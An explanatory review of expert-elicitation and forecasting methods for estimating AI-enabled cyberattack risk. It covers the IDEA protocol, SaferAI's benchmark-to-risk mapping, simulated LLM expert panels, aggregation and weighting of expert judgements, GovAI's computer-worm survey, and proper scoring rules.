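Panel members use the discussion to share evidence and find out whether they have read the question differently. They don't have to agree at the end. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) lists forced consensus as one of the biases that such methods reduce.

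In the reef study, discussion revealed a participant's misunderstanding that no formula for combining answers would have shown. One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count per two-minute survey, and the participant answered 60. Within days, after seeing the other answers, the participant realised this was a mistake and changed it to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14.

Accuracy improved modestly overall. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess, 36 ended up more accurate. The eight groups' combined 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before discussion and 77% after. Six of the eight groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. But when a group's combined best guess moved, it moved closer to the truth only 52% of the time. The study had no comparison group that revised its answers without discussion, so some of the gain may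 have come from asking people to think twice.

Each group had five to nine people in the final round. Combining the estimates of all 58 people who stayed to the end did no better than the average group. Because about a quarter of participants dropped out after the first round, Hemming and colleagues recommend recruiting 10 to 12 people per group. They found no advantage in keeping the dropouts' first answers.

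### The four-step question

For a quantity, IDEA asks each expert four things in order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

Asking for the extremes first makes people consider how they could be wrong before they commit to a best guess. The fourth question asks how sure they are of the range they chose. Hemming and colleagues cite research in which people were less overconfident with this approach than when everyone was asked for a range at a set confidence level, such as 80%.

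The ranges then need rescaling to a common confidence level, because one expert's 60% range can't be compared with another's 95% range. Let *b* be the best guess, *l* the lowest value, *u* the highest, *c* the expert's stated confidence and *t* the target level. The rescaled limits are:

- new lowest = *b* − (*b* − *l*) × *t*/*c*
- new highest = *b* + (*u* − *b*) × *t*/*c*

Suppose three invented experts estimate how many ransomware attacks on hospitals an official body will record next year, and the organiser wants 80% ranges.

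| Expert | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Confidence | Range at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faye | 10 | 20 | 60 | 60% | 7 to 73 |
| Goran | 10 | 20 | 60 | 95% | 12 to 54 |
| Hana | 5 | 20 | 40 | 50% | 0 to 52 |

Faye and Goran gave the same three values, but Faye was much less sure of her range, so the organiser has to widen hers and narrow his. Hana's adjusted lower limit is −4, which is impossible for a count, so the organiser sets it to zero.

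The formula is rough because it assumes that a range grows in proportion to confidence. If an expert's beliefs follow a bell curve, moving from 50% to 80% confidence should make the range 1.9 times as wide, but the formula makes it only 1.6 times as wide, so stretched ranges tend to be too narrow. Hemming and colleagues accept this because the rescaled ranges are mainly for starting the discussion, and each expert can correct them in the second round. If the ranges will be used in a calculation, asking the experts for them again at the common confidence level is safer.

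IDEA usually drops the fourth question when experts estimate the probability of a single event. The event will either happen or not, so it is hard to check an expert's confidence that "the true probability" lies between 10% and 30%.

### From benchmark tasks to attack risk

SaferAI used IDEA to connect test scores with harm. In the pilot, Murray and colleagues asked experts only for the probability that a criminal group which had already got past the earlier stages of an attack would succeed in creating malware. Professional forecasters had put this at 25% for a group without AI. The experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, the set of hacking-competition tasks described earlier. Human teams' fastest times on these tasks ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the criminals' AI system could solve, and estimated the probability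 again.

The experts had 15 minutes per task: seven and a half to read and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. They put the probability at 30% to 35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve essentially all of Cybench. The team excluded the answers of two experts, a large share of such a small workshop, because they turned out to have misread the question. A practice question with an obvious answer would have revealed the misreading before the real estimates began.

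The main study has nine attack models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates yearly losses from the number of attackers, how often each attacker tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Human experts worked on only one model, ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight, a language model playing five different cybersecurity experts supplied the AI estimates, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

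*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to map benchmark performance to risk estimates. For each risk factor, such as the number of attackers, the team chose a benchmark and about five of its tasks, ordered by difficulty. The experts then estimated the factor's value, assuming that a given task was the hardest the AI system could solve more than nine times in ten. They also had to consider what else such a system could probably do. The experts were trained in forecasting, and superforecasters led the discussion and questioned their reasoning.

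Each expert answers 50 questions per round, one for each combination of ten factors and five tasks. Each answer consists of four numbers, so an expert gives 200 numbers per round, along with the reasons for them. To reduce the work somewhat, the team left out any step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time without AI, since AI can't improve much on that rate.

When a company releases a better model, an analyst can reuse the mapping by finding the hardest task the model solves and reading off the experts' estimates, without reconvening the experts. But the method assumes that a model that solves a hard task can also solve all the easier ones, which isn't always true. Some tasks also take people a long time because they are tedious rather than difficult. Neither benchmark in the study tests the ability to deceive people, which many attacks depend on. The mapping will also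 stop being useful for new models once models can solve every task on the list, and they had already solved most of Cybench by the end of 2025.

### What went wrong, and a measure that is easy to misread

Some experts in the main study made visible mistakes. One estimated a risk factor at only a third of its value for attackers without AI, and seems to have overlooked that value. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks, as though the AI system's capability made no difference. A form could flag both patterns immediately and prompt the expert to confirm the answer. It shouldn't correct answers automatically, since an expert might believe that better hacking skills wouldn't change, say, the size of ransom payments.

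Experts also disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while a count has no upper limit. Disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, so these estimates are least certain for the most capable models.

Murray and colleagues also calculated a score for each expert that they call "coherence to consensus". For each of an expert's answers, they measured how wide the expert's range was and how far the best guess was from the group's average. The score is the rank correlation between the two. Experts score close to 1 if their ranges are widest where their best guesses are furthest from the group's average. The nine experts' scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38.

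The true values don't enter into the calculation, so this measure doesn't track accuracy. Suppose a group's average answer is 40% and the truth is 10%. An expert who says 40% with a narrow range is coherent but wrong, while one who says 10% with a narrow range, perhaps because she has investigated such attacks herself, gets a lower score even though she is right. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the whole group might be far from the truth. The measure would be a bad basis for weighting the experts, but it is useful for choosing whom to question in the discussion, because a confident outlier has either made a mistake or knows something the others don't.

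The nine models' results need similar caution. They suggest that the AI systems of late 2025 increased expected losses for seven of the nine types of attack, but Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

### Language models as panellists

Lorenz and Fritz ran the whole Delphi process with language models, which takes minutes. Five instances of a model each played a different expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, and gave estimates with reasons. Another instance summarised these without attribution, and the panel then revised its estimates.

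Nobody knows the true values of most of the quantities such a panel would estimate, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested it on known benchmark results. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to predict it from the other systems' scores and descriptions. In the February 2026 version of the paper, the correlation between predicted and true scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.95 across three benchmarks and two models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. A later version reports 0.91 to 0.98.

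These figures are high, but a correlation measures only whether predictions rise and fall with the truth. A panel that was 20 points too high every time would still have a correlation of 1. The task was also fairly easy, because the panel could see how similar systems had done. On one benchmark, the correlation was about 0.82 even when the researchers removed all names and descriptions and left only a table of numbers. A panel estimating how many criminal groups will take up ransomware has no comparable figures to work from.

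Lorenz and Fritz then compared their panels with the two groups of experts from SaferAI's pilot. On average, the two human groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's panel differed from the first group by only 5.0 points, so it was closer to that group than the second group was, but it must have differed from the second group by at least 11.6 points (16.6 − 5.0). Seven people finished the workshop, so each human group was tiny, and agreement with one of them is weak evidence that the estimates are right. The 16.6-point difference may be the more useful result, because it suggests how much a small panel's estimates can depend on who is on it.

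One objection to simulated experts is that the models may have seen the benchmark results in training. Lorenz and Fritz's better reply is that predictions were just as good on the two benchmarks published after both models' training data ended as on Cybench, which was published before. They also argue that memorization would have made the Cybench predictions better without names and descriptions, when in fact they were poor without them and improved greatly with them. This second argument isn't convincing, because removing the names would also stop a model from matching remembered scores to names.

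A second objection is that five instances of one model aren't five experts. The results largely support this. In the first round, changing the role that a model played moved its estimates by 2.4 points on average, while giving the same role to a different model moved them by 4.8. After the panel revised its answers, the difference between roles fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. The ranges were also unreliable and contained the true value between 39% and 80% of the time. Lorenz and Fritz accept that a simulated panel's final spread understates its uncertainty. They recommend looking at the first-round spread and at disagreement between different models.

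Simulated experts also differ most from human experts on quantities, where the stakes are highest. In SaferAI's main study, their probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Once the team had combined all the factors, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. These results don't show which estimate was closer to the truth. Lorenz and Fritz rightly point out that human panels can't be checked on such quantities either, but that is a reason to distrust both kinds of panel.

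The strongest argument for simulated panels is that they are easy to rerun. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware exercise, their panels' estimates of ransom payments were oddly low. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and they pay about $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts had multiplied these figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims, but the question was about those who pay. With a clearer question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. An organiser could use a simulated panel to find ambiguous questions before putting them to the real experts. Adding its answers to the human ones would be harder to justify.

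### Combining the answers

After the final round, the organiser must combine the experts' answers into one. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* distinguishes two ways to do this. The group can agree on a figure, or the organiser can apply a formula. IDEA uses a formula, and the choice of formula can greatly change the result.

Suppose five experts give the probability of a serious attack as 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The median is the middle answer, 10%. The mean is the sum divided by five, 19.4%. To find the geometric mean of odds, we convert each probability to odds by dividing it by the probability that the event won't happen, so 20% becomes 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. We then multiply the five odds together and take the fifth root, which gives 0.135. Converting this back to a probability gives 0.135/1.135 = 11.9%.

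The table shows what happens when one expert's answer changes.

| Five answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% | 10% | 19.4% | 11.9% |
| 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 90% | 10% | 25.4% | 16.2% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% | 10% | 19.0% | 6.9% |

Neither change affects the median. That is good if the extreme answer is a typing error, but bad if it comes from the only panellist who has seen the relevant intelligence. High answers move the mean a lot, but it barely changes if a low answer is 0.1% instead of 2%. The mean is the natural choice if the organiser thinks one of the experts is right but has no idea which. The geometric mean of odds is much more sensitive to a drop from 2% to 0.1%, because the odds become about 20 times longer. This gives weight to experts who have good reasons for very low figures, but a single careless "0%" makes the whole panel's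 answer zero.

An agency that takes precautions at 15% would act on the first row's mean but not on its median. The organiser should therefore choose the formula before seeing any answers, to avoid picking the one that gives a convenient result.

LEAP usually reports medians, but it uses means when people divide 100% among several scenarios, because the medians may not add up to 100%. If three people each give 80% to a different one of three scenarios and 10% to each of the other two, the median for every scenario is 10%, and the medians total only 30%.

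Combining ranges raises a similar problem. Hemming and colleagues averaged all the lower limits and all the upper limits. If one expert says 10 to 20 and another says 80 to 90, this method gives 45 to 55, a range neither expert believes. SaferAI's main study instead ran a simulation that repeatedly picked one expert at random and drew values for every factor from that expert's ranges, so the final distribution kept the disagreement. In the human panel's results, the mean total risk was above the middle half of the simulated outcomes. A headline figure based on that mean would mostly reflect a minority of very high estimates, so the organiser should publish the median and the spread beside it.

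### Weighting experts by their record

All of these formulas give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. These "seed" questions come from the same field as the real ones, and the organiser knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them.

For each seed question, the expert gives three values, which the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

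An expert's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss the expected split of 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent across the four bands by at least as much. On ten seed questions, one true answer falls in Ines's lowest band, four in each middle band and one in her highest, which gives her a score of about 0.83. Jonas gave narrower ranges, and his counts are three, two, two and three. He expected nine of the ten answers to fall inside his ranges, but only four did, and his score is about 0.002.

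The model then multiplies each expert's calibration score by an information score, which is higher for experts with narrower ranges. Even if Jonas's information score is twice Ines's, Ines gets more than 99% of the weight. Most versions also give no weight to experts below a minimum calibration score, so an expert can't gain influence just by giving narrow ranges.

Weighting experts by their performance has a good record in other fields. Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies which found that it can improve a group's estimates. Hannes Holm and colleagues have applied Cooke's model to cybersecurity experts.

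With few seed questions, though, one or two answers can change the weights a lot. If only four of Jonas's ten answers had fallen outside his range, split evenly between the two ends, his score would have been about 0.10, roughly fifty times his actual score. A panel's result could therefore depend on two trivia questions. More seed questions would help, but they take up time that the experts could spend on the real ones.

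Good seed questions are also hard to find for AI-enabled attacks. They need to resemble the real questions, and there are few reliable figures on what AI has added to attacks so far. An organiser could use an incident-response company's unpublished counts, or official statistics due within a few weeks. Those would show whether an expert's ranges are generally too narrow, but they would show little about the expert's judgement of criminals, as is true of a record on test scores. With a panel of fewer than ten, a cautious organiser might calculate the result with equal weights and with Cooke's, publish both, and investigate any large difference.

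## Breaking an attack into parts: a survey on computer worms

SaferAI's panel estimated ten separate factors for a ransomware attack, but nobody asked the panel for the total risk. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the AI governance research nonprofit GovAI, sought estimates of both the separate factors and the total risk. They wanted to know how much the expected damage from worms, which are malicious programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, would rise because of better AI. They considered only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data.

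Halstead and Righetti start with two attacks in 2017. By their estimates, WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both used hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and that an unknown group had leaked a month or two earlier. Lone hackers had released many worms between 1998 and 2005, until software companies improved their security. In the data set that Halstead and Righetti used, the only major worms since 2009 are WannaCry and NotPetya, which both followed the leak. They conclude that the main obstacle to such attacks is a shortage of what they call elite exploits, which are pieces of code that give an attacker extensive control of widely used software without the victim doing anything.

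The same history also contains evidence against this. After the leak, anyone could have used the exploits, and many lone hackers would presumably have liked to, but North Korea and Russia launched the two big worms. Perhaps the rest of the work is also too hard for one person. Or perhaps lone hackers could have done it, but not in the few months before most users installed the fix.

### The model

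Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes, based on categories from RAND. The numbers in the last column come from their survey and are rough.

| Class | Resources for one operation | How many exist |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | About 1 million |
| Lone professionals | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
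| Organised groups, mostly criminal | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | 100 to 1,000 |
| Mid-tier states, such as North Korea and Iran | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | 10 to 50 |
| Leading states, such as the US, China and Russia | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | About 5 |

Each class has two parameters. Capability is the probability that a randomly chosen member could launch a data-damaging worm within a year if it wanted to. Willingness is the probability that at least one member would launch one if it could. Multiplying them gives *pᵢ*, the chance that class *i* attacks during the year. The chance that at least one class attacks is then:

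P(attack) = 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply together". Each (1 − *pᵢ*) is the chance that one class doesn't attack, so their product is the chance that none does. The calculation below uses invented numbers for a case where AI improves the capability of every class except the leading states.

| Class | Willingness | Capability now | *pᵢ* now | Capability with AI | *pᵢ* with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
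| Hobbyists | 95% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0.95% |
| Lone professionals | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 20% | 18% |
| Organised groups | 20% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 6% |
| Mid-tier states | 5% | 40% | 2% | 60% | 3% |
| Leading states | 4% | 95% | 3.8% | 95% | 3.8% |

Without the AI improvement, the chance of no attack is 1 × 0.991 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.962 = 0.925, so the chance of an attack is 7.5%. With it, the product falls to 0.712 and the chance of an attack rises to 28.8%. (Simply adding the last column gives 31.75%, which is too high because it double-counts years in which more than one class attacks.)

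Expected damage is the probability of an attack times the damage it would do. If a worm would cause $20 billion in damage, expected damage is about $1.50 billion a year now and $5.75 billion with better AI. The difference, $4.25 billion a year, is the marginal damage from the AI improvement.

Halstead and Righetti count only the first major worm, because they saw no good way to model how it might inspire imitators or lead companies to improve their defences. They also leave out any help that AI gives defenders. They supplied the damage figures themselves, using a range of $1 billion to $150 billion for the survey respondents' version of the model.

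### Elite Exploit Uplift

Halstead and Righetti represented more capable AI with an imaginary trial, run at the end of 2025, which finds that frontier AI enables 25% of lone professionals to find flaws and write elite exploits for them, given three months of full-time work. They call this Elite Exploit Uplift. Respondents were to assume that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards, unless a question was worded otherwise.

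This is a better condition than "AI becomes very good at hacking" because it specifies the attacker, the task, the share who succeed and the time they have. It leaves out how much computing power the hackers can use, which can matter a great deal.

Elite Exploit Uplift also fits awkwardly with the model, which assumes for simplicity that all members of a class are equally capable. Under Elite Exploit Uplift, a quarter of lone professionals can write elite exploits and the rest can't. Suppose there are 10,000 lone professionals, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of being willing to release a worm in a given year. The chance that at least one is willing is 86%. If we treat 25% as the chance that the whole class is capable, the chance of an attack is 0.25 × 0.86, or about 22%. But if 2,500 of them are capable, the chance that at least one of those is willing is 39%. Both figures ignore the other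 steps in making a worm. Halstead and Righetti say in a footnote that a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better.

### When the parts depend on each other

The formula treats the classes as independent. Suppose two classes each have a 20% chance of attacking in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of at least one attack is 36%. But if both will attack when a certain AI model leaks and neither will otherwise, the chance is only 20%, and both classes attack in any year that either does.

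Dependence can also make the formula's answer too low. Halstead and Righetti point out that an AI system able to write elite exploits would probably be good at the rest of the programming too. In their median estimates, lone professionals have an 8% chance of completing the other steps once they have an exploit, and there is an 85% chance that at least one is willing. If AI helps only with exploits, the chance of an attack from this class is 0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85, or 1.7%. If the same AI also raises the 8% to 80%, the chance of an attack is 17%. An expert who answers each question separately could easily miss this tenfold difference.

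Probability and damage can also depend on each other. Suppose users are equally likely to install security fixes slowly or quickly next year. If they are slow, there is a 30% chance of a worm, which would cost $50 billion. If they are quick, there is a 10% chance of a worm, which would cost $10 billion. Multiplying the average probability (20%) by the average damage ($30 billion) gives $6 billion, but the correct expected damage is half of $15 billion plus half of $1 billion, or $8 billion.

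A Bayesian network is a diagram for keeping track of such links. Each variable is a node, and arrows show which variables influence which. Each node has a table with the probability of each of its states, given the states of the nodes that point to it. In the example, "speed of fixes" would have one arrow to "worm attack" and another to "damage". The network gives the correct $8 billion, and it can also be used to infer causes from effects. If a worm strikes, the probability that users were slow rises from 50% to 75%, because slow years have three times as many worms. The expected damage from a worm that has just struck is therefore $40 billion, not $30 billion.

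Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that companies should base their capability thresholds on networks like this. They object that most current thresholds are yes-or-no cut-offs that depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". A few have included numbers, such as the AI company Magic's reference to a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, or the doubling of an operator's productivity that OpenAI proposed in an early framework and later dropped. With a network, a company could instead set a limit on the probability of a given harm and recalculate that probability whenever new test results or incident reports arrive.

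The method can combine expert opinion with data by treating the opinion as a small imaginary data set. For example, an organiser might count an expert's estimate of 20% as two successes in ten trials. If five of ten real trials then succeed, the combined estimate is 7 out of 20, or 35%. The organiser has to decide how many imaginary trials an expert's opinion is worth, and with so little real data, that choice can largely determine the answer.

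Cyber risk seems well suited to this approach because, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes, attacks can spread across connected systems. But Bayesian networks require many probabilities. A yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no nodes pointing to it needs 32, and experts would have to supply most of them. To avoid that burden, SaferAI treated the risk factors as independent in the nine attack models in its main study, even though it built them as Bayesian networks. Whether a Bayesian network accounts for dependence therefore depends on which arrows it contains.

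### The survey

Halstead and Righetti ran their survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They twice tested draft questions on a few experts and superforecasters, rewriting the questions each time based on how people had interpreted them. They invited 33 people to the main survey. In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts responded, though two of the experts answered a shorter version. Participants received about $700 on average.

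Respondents also received a 16-page briefing, abridged from a draft of the report. Halstead and Righetti removed their own probabilities from it to avoid anchoring, in which people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen. They now think sharing the full report would have been better, because respondents would have had more information and any disagreement with the report would have been easier to understand.

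Besides the model's parameters, respondents in the first wave directly estimated the probability that at least one data-damaging worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. They gave one estimate assuming AI stopped improving and another assuming Elite Exploit Uplift. The median expert gave 41% with the uplift, 3.5 times the figure without it (about 12%). The median superforecaster gave 15% with the uplift, three times the figure without it (about 5%).

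Respondents also estimated the total damage from all such worms in 2026. Elite Exploit Uplift raised the median expert's expected damage from about $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster's from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti consider the starting figures implausibly high, since they are about ten times what one would expect from past worms.

The two groups agreed more closely about how much AI would multiply the risk than about how large the risk is. The estimate that AI would about triple the risk is probably the most useful result for deciding whether a new ability deserves precautions. Deciding how much to spend on them also requires knowing the starting risk, because tripling a 5% risk adds 10 percentage points and tripling a 12% risk adds 24.

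The 41% is also conditional on anyone being able to download a very capable model without safeguards, so quoting it as the overall chance of such a worm striking would be misleading. Respondents also considered two more cautious ways of releasing such a model. In one, the company keeps control of the model and trains it to refuse dangerous requests. In the other, selected defenders get unrestricted access four months before everyone else. The median respondent in both groups thought that each policy would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months would be long enough to fix what the defenders found.

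### Where the groups disagreed

The survey answers come from a smaller second wave of only four experts. All four agreed that some hobbyists and lone professionals would release a worm, and that almost none of them could write an elite exploit without better AI. They disagreed much more about organised groups and states. The table gives their median answers for a world without further AI progress.

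| | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised groups: willing | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| Organised groups: can write elite exploits | 6% | 1% | 25% |
| Mid-tier states: willing | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| Mid-tier states: can write elite exploits | 33% | 27% | 70% |
| Leading states: willing | 3% | 35% | 5% |
| Leading states: can write elite exploits | 95% | 94% | 95% |

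The widest gap is over the willingness of organised groups. Halstead and Righetti note that no criminal group is known to have released a worm that it expected to cause destruction on a national scale, probably because of the police attention it would attract. The criminals behind Conficker, a worm released in 2008, never used it for a major attack because it had spread so widely that using it became too risky. But this class has hundreds of members, including terrorist organisations, and the question is whether even one would be willing. Some of the gap could come from respondents who thought of a typical criminal group instead of the most reckless one. The survey had no discussion like the one in the IDEA protocol, which would have revealed this.

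The disagreement also affects who seems most dangerous. Multiplying each group's medians, including those for the other steps in making a worm, puts the yearly chance of an attack at roughly 4% for Halstead and Righetti, 38% for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters. Most of the risk in the experts' figures comes from leading states, which can already write elite exploits and so have little to gain from AI that writes them, while most of the risk in the superforecasters' figures comes from organised groups and mid-tier states, whose capability could still rise a lot. A government that saw only the 38% and 26% might think the experts and superforecasters broadly agreed, although the two groups would probably recommend different precautions.

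Halstead and Righetti report fairly little disagreement about capability among themselves, the median expert and the median superforecaster. But where their own evidence was ambiguous, they had moved their estimates roughly into line with the survey, so the agreement on those figures isn't independent support.

### How much weight the answers can bear

With eight experts, the median depends on the two middle answers, so one person changing their mind could move it considerably. Halstead and Righetti also used a convenience sample, meaning they recruited experts who were easy to reach. Some of those experts had commented on earlier drafts of the report, so they may have been unusually interested in worms or unusually sympathetic to the report's argument. A larger survey recruited in the same way would give a steadier median but wouldn't remove this bias.

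Nobody will ever score the main forecasts either. One set assumed that AI would stop improving, but it improved rapidly. The other assumed that a study at the end of 2025 would find Elite Exploit Uplift, but Halstead and Righetti say that AI models were still weak at writing exploits then. Respondents knew that most of the questions were hypothetical and that they were being paid for their time rather than their accuracy, so they had no financial incentive to forecast carefully.

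Halstead and Righetti therefore ask readers to treat their results as order-of-magnitude estimates. Even at that level of precision, their two methods produce different results. The modeled marginal damage from Elite Exploit Uplift is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. In the direct answers, the difference between the medians is about $52 billion for the experts and $23 billion for the superforecasters.

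### Do the parts beat a direct question?

That gap doesn't show which method is more accurate, because the two measured different things. The model counted only the first worm and used Halstead and Righetti's own damage figures, while the direct question covered every worm in the year and asked respondents to estimate the damage themselves.

Experiments on simpler problems suggest that breaking a question into parts helps in some cases and hurts in others. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, had 280 people estimate quantities such as the number of car accidents in the US each year. Some estimated the quantity directly, and others estimated several components that were then multiplied together. For six very large numbers, the median error fell from a factor of about 27 to a factor of about 8. For four smaller numbers, it rose from a factor of about 3 to about 10.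 (The paper describes the improvement for large numbers as roughly 20-fold, but that figure comes from subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives an improvement of about three times.)

Decomposition failed worst on a question about how many Argentines moved to the US each year. Direct estimates were off by a factor of 5 and decomposed ones by a factor of 47. The parts were no easier to estimate than the whole, and people's errors on them were not independent. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that if two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). If each of SaferAI's ten factors had the same bias, the product would be more than six times the true value.

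An earlier experiment by Denniston and Gordon, *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, found that decomposition helped most when people knew little about the subject. That is encouraging for questions about worms, but the later paper reanalysed the same data, so the experiment adds little further evidence. Decomposition also doesn't seem to correct overconfidence. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, programming students estimated how long their projects would take. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of their estimates, whether or not they had divided the work into subtasks.

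Worms differ from all of these because they depend on an adversary's decision. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) studied decisions by public figures, such as whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. The 96 participants first gave a direct probability. They then estimated how likely success would have to be before the person would act, and how likely it was. If the second figure is higher than the first, the estimates imply that the person will probably act. In about 30% of cases, the direct forecast contradicted these estimates, and few participants resolved the contradiction when they could revise. So the choice of method can change an expert's answer even without new information. With only three events to check against, the experiment provides little evidence about which method is more accurate.

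*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review according to which many proposals for decomposition rested on "an act of faith".

After publishing an online summary of their ransomware work, SaferAI's staff debated the question with a critic. The critic preferred to show experts a new AI model, describe everything it can do, and ask how much damage they expect. He objected to multiplying estimates for the parts mainly because attackers and defenders respond to each other. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more people will try it, and if losses become severe, companies and governments will step in. An expert can allow for this in a direct answer, but a fixed formula leaves it out.

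SaferAI replied that experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about. Given a broad question, each expert might imagine a different attack. SaferAI also wanted to know which steps contribute most to the risk, which a single overall estimate can't show. But it conceded that errors in combining the parts might cancel out the benefit of asking about them separately.

The critic has the better argument about the total. SaferAI also said that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. The critic answered that if experts agree on every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. An organiser who asks only about the parts never learns of that disagreement and combines the parts with their own formula. SaferAI is right that a total alone gives a defender little help in deciding what to fix, and that experts who picture different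 attacks are in effect answering different questions. Halstead and Righetti's compromise of asking about a few parts and also directly about the total is a good one, provided that both cover the same attacks over the same period.

An experiment could settle much of this. An organiser could choose a few dozen cyber quantities that official bodies or security companies will publish within six months, such as the number of ransomware attacks on hospitals, and randomly assign experts to estimate either the total or its parts. Both groups would need the same amount of time, since otherwise any advantage from estimating the parts might only reflect extra thought. The parts should be things that somebody will measure, so that the organiser can tell whether an error came from a bad estimate or from the formula. Some questions should cover periods when attackers or defenders are likely to change their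 behaviour, because the critic expects multiplication to fail there. If decomposed estimates were more accurate even in those periods, his objection would be much weaker. SaferAI has said it would like to compare the two approaches but has lacked the time and the money to pay experts. Putting one of its attack models to a human panel took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

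## Scoring the forecasts

Comparing decomposed estimates with direct ones, or one panel with another, requires a rule that scores each forecast against the outcome. It should be a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

Some rules that look fair fail this test. One sets the penalty to the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counting "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0. Under this rule, an expert who believes an attack has a 20% chance of happening does better by saying 0% than by saying 20%. Her expected penalty is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.20 if she says 0%, and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 if she says 20%.

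### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score squares the distance:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

The Brier score for a yes-or-no forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In AI Digest's 2025 survey, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would rate a model Medium or higher on cybersecurity by the end of the year. OpenAI did, so the median forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it hadn't, the score would have been 0.36.

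To see why the rule is proper, let *q* be the probability that the forecaster really believes. Her expected score is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The expert's forecast does not affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only if *p* = *q*. The expert who believes the probability is 20% now expects a score of 0.16 if she reports 20% and 0.20 if she reports 0%.

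The logarithmic score is −ln(*p*) if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Lower is again better, and the 60% forecast scores 0.51. The expected score is −*q* ln(*p*) − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), and its slope in *p* is (*p* − *q*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)). This is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when it is above, so the expected score is lowest at *p* = *q*.

The Brier and logarithmic rules differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. If an event happens, forecasts of 10% and 1% get Brier scores of 0.81 and 0.98, which are fairly close, but logarithmic scores of 2.3 and 4.6. A forecast of 0% gets an infinite logarithmic score. The choice of rule therefore matters most for very rare attacks.

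Someone who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69. *Kairosis* (2024) analysed 650 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus and found that individual forecasts averaged 0.179 and 0.560. The crowd's median forecasts did better, at 0.138 and 0.438. Scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are, so these averages aren't a pass mark, and only people who answered the same questions can be compared fairly. For example, the crowd that gave 4% to a state attack on infrastructure got a Brier score of 0.0016, mostly because the question was always likely to end in "No".

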